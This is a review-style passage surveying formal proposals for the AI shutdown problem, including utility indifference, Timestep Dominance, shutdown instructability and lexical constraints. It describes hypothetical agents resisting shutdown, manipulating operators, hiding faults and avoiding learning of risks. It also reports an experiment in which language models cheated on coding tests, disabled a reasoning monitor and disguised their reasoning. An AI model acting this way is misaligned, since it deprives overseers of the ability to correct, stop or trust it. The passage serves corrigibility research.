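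This definition ignores side effects. An agent has no instrumental control incentive if its best policy always changes the operator's mind but the change does nothing for its score. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, uses a separate term, "impact incentive", for influence of either kind, whether instrumental or a side effect. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) also distinguishes an intention, which concerns why the agent chose its policy, from an incentive, which concerns whether the agent would gain or lose from having control.

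### An agent that won't push people into the river

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) turns this idea into a way of training agents. It calls part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to write a good reward for and easy to harm on purpose. A person's political beliefs might be an example. The designer scores each action as though the delicate part had developed as it would after a default action, without trying to say which beliefs are good.

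In their illustration, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1. The short path would earn 10, but somebody is in the way, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes them in and collects 10. Under the new objective, the agent has to evaluate the short path as though the person were still there. That path therefore scores nothing, and the agent takes the long one. But if the person ends up in the river for some other reason, the agent takes the short path.

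An agent trained like this wouldn't disable a shutdown button to keep itself running. But if the button broke by itself, the agent would have no reason to repair it. Soares and colleagues wanted agents that would at least report the fault.

The method also doesn't prevent the agent from influencing the shutdown decision as a side effect. In the progress-report example, both reports now score 8.2, because the agent must assume that the operator reacts as they would to the plain one. Suppose the flattering report is also quicker to write, and the time saved is worth 0.1. The agent then chooses the flattering report, which scores 8.3, and the chance of a press still falls to 0.1, even though avoiding shutdown was not the agent's motive.

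Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that removing the incentive is enough only if the delicate part is "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. They tested the method on a simulated recommendation system whose users grow more interested in whatever they see. Users' preferences still drifted, though less than under ordinary training and with no real loss of accuracy. Even random recommendations caused some drift. They also warn that the content a particular user finds most interesting may happen to radicalise that user. Similarly, the reports most useful for an agent's work may happen to reassure its operators.

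The scores are also hard to calculate. When a decision has effects over several steps, experiments alone can't separate the effect that passes through the operator's mind from the rest. The designer needs a simulation or further assumptions about how the operator would have reacted.

Farquhar and colleagues treat Armstrong's "what would the human have said?" method as a special case of their own, with the reward function as the delicate part. Their version lets the designer protect the teacher's mind as well, which removes the agent's incentive to drug the teacher. It also removes the incentive to make the teacher smile by honest means, such as telling a good joke, because a joke also works by affecting the teacher's mind. This loss matters less for shutdown, because an agent that gains nothing by pleasing its operators can still be rewarded for doing its task well.

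### What indifference leaves out

Utility indifference and causal indifference apply the same idea directly to the shutdown order. Utility indifference adds a bonus to the agent's utility when the shutdown button is pressed, so that the agent loses nothing from the press. If carrying on is worth 10 and shutting down is worth 4, the bonus is 6.

The Arbital entry on the subject describes a flaw in Armstrong's original version. Suppose the agent deletes the part of its code that makes it shut down properly, so that the best it could score after the shutdown button is pressed is 0 instead of 4. The bonus then rises from 6 to 10 to make up the difference. The agent loses nothing by deleting the code, so it will do so if that helps its ordinary work at all.

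Carey and Everitt describe the more general problem. Before an order arrives, a utility-indifferent agent plans as if none could come. It therefore has no reason to prepare for one, and may build other agents that won't stop. Causal indifference corrects this by having the agent maximise

E[R_C | do(no press)] + E[R_S | do(press)]

where R_C rewards carrying on and R_S rewards shutting down. The "do" means that the agent imagines an outside force setting the button, so the press is no evidence of anything that came before it. The agent has to be ready for both cases and gains nothing by making either more likely.

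Carey and Everitt then construct a case in which both methods fail. An operator is equally likely to want a shutdown or not, and if the agent does not manipulate them, they ask for one exactly when they want it. Manipulation helps the agent slightly with its ordinary task, but may also stop the operator from asking. Both kinds of agent manipulate the operator and then obey whatever the operator says. On average, the operator is worse off than if the agent had shut down.

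The agent here manipulates the person deliberately, but not to avoid a shutdown order. A rule about motives has to specify what the agent mustn't try to influence, and if it specifies only the order, the agent can still manipulate the person for other reasons.

### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Carey and Everitt's own definition, "shutdown instructability", doesn't depend on motives. The agent acts, the human asks for a shutdown or doesn't, and the agent responds. U measures how well things go for the human, with 0 as neutral, and U₀ is what U would be if the agent shut down. There are three requirements:

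- Obedience: P(shutdown | do(request)) = 1.
- Vigilance: if E[U | what the human sees] < E[U₀ | what the human sees], the human requests a shutdown.
- Caution: E[U₀] ≥ 0.

Obedience covers requests that the agent never expected to receive, and a shutdown counts only if any agents it has built stop too. Under vigilance, the human may request shutdown more often than necessary, but must request it whenever continuing looks worse than stopping. The agent must ensure that the human remains vigilant in this sense. Caution is required because an agent could otherwise make itself indispensable. For example, if it arranged a power network so that shutting the agent down would cause a blackout, a sensible operator would leave it running.

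Together, these requirements guarantee that the human does no worse than neutral on average. To see why, consider any situation the human might face when deciding. If carrying on looks worse than stopping, the human asks, the agent stops, and the result is U₀. Otherwise, carrying on is at least as good as stopping, given what the human sees. Averaging over all the situations gives

E[U] ≥ E[U₀] ≥ 0

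In their chatbot example, the user is equally likely to value the conversation or to want it over. A chatbot that doesn't manipulate the user and stops when asked has an expected U of 1/2. Another chatbot manipulates the user so that their requests are reversed, then does the opposite of what they ask. It stops exactly when the user would want it to, but the user isn't in control. If the user came to care only about whether the chatbot follows requests, this chatbot would score −1, while shutting down would score 0.

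Carey and Everitt prove that obedience and vigilance together are equivalent to passing a test of this kind. The agent must remain at least as good as a shutdown under any change to the human's values and behaviour that doesn't damage the human's vigilance.

Their definition suits human operators better than unriggability does. It allows operators to press the button because of what the agent has done, good work to make a press less likely, and the agent to warn operators of a fault. If operators have overlooked available evidence, the definition may even require the agent to point it out. Whether an agent meets the definition can therefore depend on how attentive its operator is. The definition can also be tested without looking inside the agent, since it concerns only behaviour and its results.

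Human vigilance does not prevent all manipulation. Carey and Everitt give the example of an agent that cures cancer while manipulating a human into giving it more computing power. A vigilant human needn't stop the agent as long as the human is still better off with it running. The agent may also manipulate people into being vigilant.

They say that an agent meeting the definition can't avoid shutdown by making threats, deceiving the human or withholding information. The selective test seems to be an exception, because vigilance depends on what the human has seen. Suppose running a sound agent is worth 1 and running a faulty one is worth -1. An agent that gets the result "fine" is equally likely to be sound or faulty, so leaving it running is worth 0 on average, the same as stopping it. An operator who leaves it running is therefore vigilant. The guarantee also holds, but only just, because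 a sound agent runs 40% of the time and a faulty one runs 40% of the time, which makes E[U] exactly 0. With a fully accurate test, E[U] would have been 0.4.

The definition is also hard to apply. To check vigilance and caution, a designer needs to know U, or what is good for the human. Carey and Everitt concede that a designer who knew this could build an agent to maximise U and would have much less need for instructions. They hope substitutes will come close enough, such as AI advisers that debate the merits of a plan, or penalties for actions with large or irreversible effects. But their theorem requires vigilance with probability 1, and they expect some existing methods to fall short.

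### No preference about when to stop

Thornley tries to avoid judgements about human welfare. An agent resists shutdown if it avoids an early shutdown by manipulating its user, but not if it avoids one by satisfying the user. Thornley thinks this distinction depends so heavily on human preferences that it may be hard to train an agent to respect it reliably. He looks for a simpler property that would work even for an agent with bad goals.

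That property is a gap in the agent's preferences. Thornley's example is a customer who has no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream. Adding chocolate chips improves the mint, but the customer still has no preference between it and the pistachio. If the two flavours had been exactly equal in value, the customer would have preferred the mint with chips. Thornley's agents have a gap like this between any two shutdown times, and no improvement to either option gives them a preference.

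To train this, he proposes giving an agent less reward for repeatedly choosing runs of the same length, in an environment where it can't see or remember its earlier choices. The agent then gets the most reward by choosing between short and long runs at random.

This might suggest that the agent would also choose at random whether to resist a shutdown. Thornley replies that a capable agent will never be certain when it will shut down. Whatever it does, it assigns some probability to every possible shutdown time, so it is choosing between gambles. It can compare two gambles separately for each shutdown time, and it prefers one if that gamble is at least as good for every time and better for some. Thornley originally called this principle Timestep Dominance, and his newer paper has a similar condition called Neutrality.

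In his main example, the agent can leave the button alone or block it. The agent loses 1 unit of whatever it values if it blocks the button, and gains 2 units if it is still running at the next step.

| | Chance of early shutdown | Total if shutdown is early | Total if shutdown is late | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave | 0.9 | 1 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Block | 0.1 | 0 | 2 | 1.8 |

An ordinary agent blocks the button because 1.8 is more than 1.2. Thornley's agent leaves the button alone because it compares 1 with 0 and 3 with 2.

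Ignoring the chance of shutdown makes the agent reckless. Suppose it can earn \$1 honestly at the first step, or steal \$2 and almost certainly get caught and shut down. Either way, it will earn \$1 at each later step if it keeps running. Whenever shutdown comes, the agent will have \$1 more if it stole, so it steals. Thornley accepts this and argues that any agent that permits shutdown will have the same fault. If an agent that cared only about money gave up \$1 to avoid provoking a shutdown, it would also give up \$1 to disable the button when the amounts and probabilities were the same. His agents will misbehave, but they will let their operators stop and retrain them.

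Thornley also discusses cases where the principle doesn't forbid resistance. An agent that makes paperclips might put its factory in the most convenient place, which happens to be on top of the only shutdown button. No other option would produce more paperclips, so the agent has no reason to build elsewhere. He proposes having several ways to shut the agent down, so that it is very unlikely to block them all by accident.

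In another case, the agent treats having resisted and survived as evidence of its own power. When that evidence makes it expect 10 units at the next step instead of 2, blocking looks worse if shutdown comes early but better if it comes late, so the principle no longer determines the choice. Thornley expects such an agent to put very little effort into resisting, because surviving with little effort would be even stronger evidence of power.

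Other researchers question whether a gap like this would last, or whether it is the right thing to train. In *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem*, Wentworth argues that incomplete preferences tend to become complete. Wentworth also objects to treating random choice as a lack of preference, arguing that the relevant test is whether the agent refuses to give up either option to get the other. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* addresses the worry about durability with formal conditions meant to ensure that such an agent stays capable and remains willing to shut down.

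Hudson objects that these agents treat even a very small chance of surviving a shutdown order as though it were guaranteed. They may therefore work as hard for a long run they will almost certainly never have as they would if they were sure to have it.

### Testing the corrigibility transformation

Hudson's own method scores each action as if the agent refused every order, and adds a small bonus for accepting orders. Hudson tested it in two small gridworlds. In one, the agent could receive shutdown signals through an official channel and an unofficial one, and had a button to disable each. It was supposed to disable the unofficial channel and leave the official one working. Agents using Hudson's method usually did this. Almost none of the others did, whether they had ordinary training, extra rewards for accepting updates or a built-in rule that forced them to accept. So the method protects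 only the channels that the designers name, and the agent might have planned for an operator pulling the plug instead.

In the other gridworld, the agent earned reward for picking ripe or unripe fruit. If it picked an unripe one under supervision, it received an update that made it pick only ripe fruit. The transformed goal produced the behaviour closest to the intended policy, although large rewards for updates did about as well overall. Agents with those large rewards sometimes ignored ripe fruit beside them and went looking for supervised fruit to receive the update.

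Hudson also tested three language models, Kimi-K2.5, GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-5-Turbo, on programming tasks that they could pass only by cheating. Hudson warned the models in the prompt that a monitor would read their reasoning and, if it found that they meant to cheat, shut them down before they could submit any code. The table gives averages for the three models.

| | Goal: pass the tests | Same goal, and told how to disable the monitor | Transformed goal |
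|---|---|---|---|
| Tried to cheat | 91.7% | 87.0% | 92.2% |
| Disabled the monitor | 0% | 73.4% | 1.0% |
| Tried to disguise their reasoning | 16.2% | 17.3% | 0.1% |

The transformed goal almost eliminated attempts to avoid shutdown but did not reduce cheating. Hudson intended this, because the method changes how an agent responds to correction, not what it otherwise tries to do. The operators or their monitor still have to notice the cheating. The monitor caught almost all of it, including cheating by models that had tried to disguise their reasoning. However, the models only read a description of the goal in their prompt, so the experiment shows that they can follow such a description. Training a model on the transformed reward might produce different results.

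Hudson acknowledges that an agent may still prevent a shutdown as an unintended side effect. An extended version of the method also covers new agents that the agent creates, but the designers have to know which actions would create agents that resist correction.

Neither Thornley's method nor Hudson's would protect Holtman's teacher. Drugging the teacher brings more smiles no matter when shutdown comes, and also if the agent refuses every order. Both methods remove the agent's reason to resist shutdown, but they don't ensure that the teacher is in a fit state to order it.

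### Five cases

The table below compares these definitions with Armstrong's two conditions in five situations:

- The agent goes to some trouble to block the button so that it can keep running.
- Before it knows whether it is faulty, and at a small cost, it replaces the operator with a weighted coin that leaves the chance of a press unchanged.
- It warns the operator of a fault, which makes a press more likely.
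- It chooses a selective test over an accurate one that is just as easy to run.
- In the course of its work, it happens to build something on top of the button.

For Armstrong's conditions, "no" means that the process fails the condition if the agent has this option at all. For the other definitions, "no" means that an agent that meets the definition won't take the option.

The coin and the selective test separate methods that otherwise look alike. Suppose again that a fault raises the value of carrying on from 10 to 30. A utility-indifferent agent judges a plan by its score if nobody presses the button. With the operator in charge, only sound agents keep running, and they score 10. With the coin, one in ten of the agents still running is faulty, and the average is 12. The agent therefore replaces the operator with the coin if doing so lowers its score by less than 2. Thornley's agent also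 considers the case where it shuts down, but that is worth 4 either way, so it too prefers the coin. For the same reason, both agents prefer the selective test to the operator, since half the agents left running under the test are faulty and the average is 20.

Causal indifference and Hudson's method avoid this because the agent has to imagine carrying on whether or not it is faulty. It then gains nothing from using the coin, which takes a little effort. The agent is indifferent between the two tests, so it might still pick the selective one by chance. These agents have no reason to hide a fault from their operators, but they also have no reason to report it unless doing so helps with the task.

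| Definition | Blocks the button | Replaces the operator with a coin | Warns of a fault | Chooses selective evidence | Covers the button by accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unriggability | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Uninfluenceability | No | No | No | No | No |
| Utility indifference | No | Yes, if faults pay | Yes | Yes, if faults pay | Yes |
| Causal indifference or a path-specific objective | No | No | Yes | Only by chance | Yes |
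| Shutdown instructability | No | No | Yes, and sometimes must | Yes, if the operator reasons well | Not if it stops a needed shutdown |
| Thornley's Timestep Dominance | No | Yes, if faults pay | Yes | Yes, if faults pay | Yes |
| Hudson's corrigibility transformation | No | No | Yes | Only by chance | Yes |

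## Non-influence as a rule that overrides every other goal

After defining interference, a designer must still decide how much weight the agent should give to avoiding it. One option is to take away some of the agent's reward whenever it interferes with the shutdown decision, but Thornley's Third Theorem gives reason to doubt that a finite penalty will always be large enough.

### Why patient agents pay to interfere

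The theorem concerns agents that will accept a loss now for a larger gain later. Write (x, y) for a run in which the agent scores x at one step and y at the next, and (x, stop) for a run in which it scores x and then someone presses the shutdown button. The agent is patient, in the sense that matters here, if for some positive numbers e, k and l it prefers

(x − e, y + ke) to (x, y)
(x, y) to (x + e, y − le)

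In other words, it will give up e now to gain ke later, and it will turn down an extra e now if that would cost it le later. Thornley also assumes that the agent can compare any two prospects, that its preferences are transitive and don't depend on what else is on offer, and that it is indifferent between runs with the same scores and the same shutdown time. There are then three cases:

- If the agent prefers (x, y) to (x, stop), it also prefers (x − e, y + ke) to (x, stop). It will give up e to prevent the press.
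- If it prefers (x, stop) to (x, y), it also prefers (x, stop) to (x + e, y − le). It will give up e to bring the press about.
- If it is indifferent between (x, y) and (x, stop), both results follow.

This is why Thornley's fact-finding agent gives up 50 facts to prevent a shutdown and discover 101 at the next step. A more patient agent will give up more for the same later gain. Designers could train agents to be impatient, but a step lasts only as long as one action, so an agent with no patience at all could hardly plan. Thornley thinks impatience is worth exploring, but making an agent impatient enough to give up less for interference also makes it less useful.

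Training an agent to dislike interfering runs into the same problem, because a patient agent may still interfere if it expects the long-term gains to outweigh its dislike. The dislike may also be too narrow, so Thornley concludes that it "can be at most part of the solution".

If non-interference has lexical priority over the task, no gain on the task is large enough to make the agent interfere. The theorem doesn't apply to such an agent, because the agent isn't indifferent between two runs with the same scores and shutdown time if it interfered in only one of them. But the ranking doesn't help the agent recognise new kinds of interference, and it makes any mistake in the wording of the rule much more harmful.

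### Three ways to deal with the invoices

Suppose a bookkeeping agent's top rule is "do not change the expected shutdown verdict", measured against a default policy of doing nothing. The agent has three options, and its operators are slightly less likely to shut it down if they see it getting work done.

| Action | Chance of a shutdown order | Change from the default | Value for the task |
|---|---|---|---|
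| Wait | 0.200 | 0 | 0 |
| File half the invoices | 0.199 | 0.001 | 6 |
| File all the invoices | 0.196 | 0.004 | 10 |

If the rule demands exactly zero influence, the agent can only wait. If the rule says to minimise influence, the agent still waits when it can, and otherwise files half the invoices, because the extra 4 from filing them all can't make up for a further change of 0.003. The task affects its choice only when two actions have exactly the same influence, which will rarely happen if the agent estimates these chances to many decimal places.

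The rule allows waiting here only because waiting is the default. If the default were to file all the invoices, the agent could file them but would not be allowed to wait. It would then be useful only for work the designers had already specified, or for other work that affected the operators in exactly the same way. Unriggability does not use a default, and this process is riggable whatever the agent does, because the three chances differ.

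The agent could also cancel out its own influence. Suppose it files all the invoices and adds a slightly alarming remark that raises the chance of a shutdown order from 0.196 back to 0.200. This has no net influence and is worth 10, so it satisfies the non-influence rule as well as waiting does and scores higher on the task. Working where the operators can't see would score the same. The rule therefore rewards the agent for frightening its operators or hiding from them, because these may be the only ways to do any work.

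A tolerance of 0.005 would allow all three options, but someone has to choose that number. Also, a hundred actions within that tolerance, each lowering the chance by 0.001, could together lower it from 0.2 to 0.1.

### Influencing people now to avoid influencing them later

"Do not influence the decision with this action" is a different instruction from "influence the decision as little as possible over the whole episode". Suppose an agent must send 20 weekly reports, each of which will shift the chance of a shutdown order by 0.01, for a total of 0.2. It could instead persuade its operators at the start to stop reading the reports, which would shift the chance once, by 0.05. The first instruction forbids this persuasion, although taken literally it also forbids the reports. An agent following the second would choose the persuasion, and if minimising total influence has lexical priority, no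 lower goal could outweigh that choice.

Moral philosophers face a similar choice about duties. D'Alessandro, in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, notes that several of them think people should violate a few rights now if this is the only way to keep themselves from violating more later. D'Alessandro imagines an AI that follows the common moral principle that avoiding harm matters much more than providing benefits. Every new person will suffer some harm, so the AI concludes that creating people is wrong. If it expects humans to use it to settle other galaxies, it can minimise its own future wrongdoing by killing or disabling everyone alive today. It would then wrong about 10¹⁰ people instead of helping to create 10²³ or more.

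An AI that also refused to do wrong along the way might still sterilise everyone if it considered that permissible. The story is far-fetched, but it is a good reason not to assume that an agent is cautious just because its highest goal is a prohibition.

The same principle can also lead to near-total inaction, since almost any action will eventually contribute to some harm. D'Alessandro points out that people would probably replace an AI that kept refusing their requests. Even doing nothing can therefore influence whether people press an agent's shutdown button.

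### The case for absolute constraints

In *Absolutist AI*, Barrington (2023) argues that some prohibitions should nevertheless be absolute. If an AI decides that it ought to kill millions of people, it is far more likely to have the wrong goals than to have found a good reason. A ban will therefore improve its behaviour in most of the cases where the ban makes a difference. The argument seems to apply equally well to an AI that decides it must not let its operators stop it.

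Barrington proposes that an agent have a duty not to interfere with the shutdown button and a duty to comply when someone presses it. The agent can still prefer to keep running. This approach doesn't require balancing the agent's preferences, as utility indifference does, or having it act as though something false were true, as the causal counterfactual does. Barrington warns that a false belief is hard to contain, because an intelligent system will draw further conclusions from it.

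Barrington deals with small risks by having the agent round them. The agent calculates the expected violation for each action, rounds it to the nearest multiple of some number, and uses the task goal to choose between actions with the same rounded figure. Suppose influence on the shutdown decision counts as a violation and the agent rounds to the nearest 0.05. All three invoice options then round to zero, so it files all the invoices. It still rejects a flattering report that lowers the chance of shutdown by 0.1 if a neutral one is available. If the only possible reports would shift the chance by 0.199 and 0.201, both round to 0.2 and the agent sends the more useful one.

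Barrington recognises that an agent could split one forbidden act into many permitted ones, and suggests rounding more finely once the agent has taken some risk. Under a rule against influence, this would leave the agent with less freedom the longer it worked with the same operators.

Rounding can also give an agent a reason not to find things out. In Barrington's example, Ronnie has a duty not to kill but no duty to save lives. He is pointing a revolver at Amber, and there is a 1% chance that the chamber is loaded. Pulling the trigger will kill her but prevent many other deaths if the chamber is loaded, and will only scare her if it is empty. If Ronnie knows whether it is loaded, he shouldn't pull the trigger in either case. But if he doesn't know, the 1% risk of killing her rounds to zero, and he should pull it because of the lives he might save. Barrington finds this plausible for someone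 who believes in absolute duties.

It is more worrying in an agent with a shutdown button. Suppose a software update is worth 10 and has a 1% chance of disconnecting the button. If the agent installs it without checking, it expects to score 10. If it checks, it must skip the update 1% of the time, which lowers its expected score to 9.9. So it does better not to check, even if checking itself doesn't lower its score. Designers could fix this by also taking more than 10 off the agent's ordinary score if the button is disconnected. Barrington says that a violation should normally count as bad in ordinary terms too, but the designers would then have to set a finite penalty high enough to outweigh the benefits of any update.

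Barrington suggests two ways to train such agents. One is to punish the agent for taking a forbidden risk even when it turns out well, such as giving a patient a pill that cures a headache but had a 50% chance of killing them. The other uses one module to propose actions and another to veto those that are too risky. Both methods require trainers who can recognise a violation. Barrington concedes that the agent will look for loopholes in its duties, so designers must specify those duties precisely. An absolute duty not to interfere therefore still depends on a good definition of interference.

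D'Alessandro doubts that adding absolute rules, such as "always obey instructions from designated humans", is an easy way to make an AI safe. A ban on any risk of a violation leaves the AI unable to act. A fixed risk threshold is arbitrary, and it gives the AI no reason to prefer the lesser of two forbidden harms, such as a thousand deaths instead of human extinction. Barrington's method handles that choice because the expected violations still differ greatly after rounding, but it is still arbitrary because someone has to choose how coarsely to round.

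### Putting obedience first

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) gives lexical priority to complying with a shutdown instruction, not to leaving the probability of that instruction unchanged. In its model, a human has told a robot either to shut down or to carry on, and the robot then decides whether to comply and how to do its task.

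They first consider a fixed bonus for complying, which has to be larger than anything the robot could gain by disobeying. If a task is worth at most 10, a bonus of 11 is enough for one task, but not for three tasks worth 30 in total. No finite bonus is enough for every possible number of tasks. An infinite bonus doesn't work either, because infinity plus 8 is no larger than infinity plus 3, so the robot's total reward would no longer distinguish good work from bad.

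Their solution is to keep the two scores separate. The robot compares its options by compliance, and looks at the task only if they are equal on that:

(complies, task score 3) beats (disobeys, task score 1,000)
(complies, task score 8) beats (complies, task score 3)

"Non-Archimedean" in their title refers to rankings of this kind, in which no number of smaller gains adds up to a larger one.

Compliance works much better than non-influence as the top-ranked goal, because many actions comply equally well. If nobody has ordered a shutdown, the bookkeeping agent complies whether it files half the invoices or all of them, so it can choose the more useful option. Benavoli and colleagues also argue that "shut down when told" is clearer than "do not kill", which could stop a robot from driving to fetch coffee because of the small risk of a fatal accident. People can also prepare for a shutdown,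 as a qualified pilot can take over from an autopilot.

They would build this priority into the robot instead of having the robot learn it from human choices. If the data don't record what the human had asked for, the robot will learn whichever response was more common. They leave open how to build the priority in.

The model's main limitation for the shutdown problem is that the robot acts after the human has already given the instruction. "Blocking" a shutdown in this model means disobeying the instruction, not persuading the human never to give it. Outside the model, an agent with this ranking might obey every shutdown order and still try to keep people from giving one, because it gets more of its task done if nobody stops it.

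A small risk of failure could make this much worse. Suppose one shutdown order in a thousand fails because one of the agent's processes keeps running, while the agent always follows instructions to carry on. If the chance of a shutdown order is 0.2, the chance of disobedience is 0.2 × 0.001 = 0.0002. Lowering the chance of an order to 0.1 halves this to 0.0001. An agent that ranked expected compliance above everything else would therefore have an overriding reason to talk its operators out of a shutdown. A duty to stop as completely as possible when told to doesn't create this incentive, because it applies only once there is an order.

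### Nayebi's ranked goals

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, replaces non-influence with four more concrete goals and ranks them above the task:

1. **Deference:** wait for human approval before acting.
2. **Switch access:** keep the off-switch working and within reach.
3. **Truthfulness:** do not lie.
4. **Low impact:** avoid actions that are hard to reverse.
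5. **Task:** do the job well.

Thorstad leaves honesty and the upkeep of safety measures out of the shutdown problem, but Nayebi treats both as more important than the task.

The setting is a version of the off-switch game in which the human and the AI assistant may each know things the other doesn't. The assistant can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for the human to approve it or switch the assistant off. Each goal has its own score, and the assistant maximises a weighted sum. The task score always lies between −B and B, so large finite weights can do the work of lexical priority. To make the assistant wait for approval, Nayebi requires

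2α₁ > 2α₃ + α₄ + 2Bα₅

where α₁ is the weight on deference, α₃ on truthfulness, α₄ on low impact and α₅ on the task. Acting without approval lowers the deference score from 1 to −1, at a cost of 2α₁, and the right-hand side is the most the assistant could gain on the other goals. Similar conditions ensure that the best policy never lies and always keeps its impact low. If the assistant learns these goals slightly wrong, the chance that it breaks one of them stays below a limit proportional to the error.

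These goals mostly concern what the assistant does rather than what its operators decide. It can therefore do good work, which makes a shutdown less likely, or report a fault, which makes one more likely, without breaking a rule. Several options will often satisfy all four higher goals, and the assistant can then choose the one that best accomplishes the task.

However, the assistant can still influence the decision by choosing which truths to tell. In Nayebi's proof, it chooses from the truthful, low-impact messages the one with the best expected task score, given how the human will respond. Take the earlier case of the doubled invoices, with a 0.8 chance of shutdown after a report and 0.05 after silence. If carrying on is worth 10 and shutting down is worth 4, the two options are worth

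Report the fault: 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 4 = 5.2
Say nothing: 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 4 = 9.7

Silence isn't a lie, so the assistant doesn't report the fault unless the low-impact goal happens to favour reporting it. Nayebi acknowledges that a truthful message can leave out crucial information, and relies on the low-impact goal to prevent irreversible harm. An assistant whose task score perfectly reflected human interests would report the fault whenever that helped people, but designers want a shutdown button because they can't be sure the score does reflect those interests.

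The method also relies heavily on the human, who has to approve every action. Nayebi gives an example in which carrying on is worth −2 and shutting down is worth −1. The human approves everything, so the assistant carries on and the result is −2, even though the assistant follows all its rules.

Setting the weights is harder when the assistant acts many times, because breaking a rule now could bring rewards at many later steps. In Nayebi's proof, large weights alone are enough only if the assistant values a reward at the next step less than a third as much as the same reward now. Such an assistant would rather discover 50 facts now than 101 at the next step, which makes it too impatient to be of much use by Thornley's standard. For more patient assistants, Nayebi relies on capping the rewards.

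Designers would also need reliable measures of honesty and impact. Nayebi says current measures work for chats of about 4,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), but agents working with tools for hours will need richer training data. If someone tampers with an agent, no general procedure can determine whether it will ever break the rules, although inspectors can check a limited number of steps.

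Nayebi's multi-step definition also includes a form of non-influence. A "control meter" tracks how much control humans have lost, and no action may raise its expected reading more than doing nothing would. The designers decide how much each action adds to the meter. Taken literally, the rule forbids any action that they consider even slightly riskier than idling. They could rate ordinary work as no riskier than idling, but then the meter would not record any control that people gradually lost through that work.
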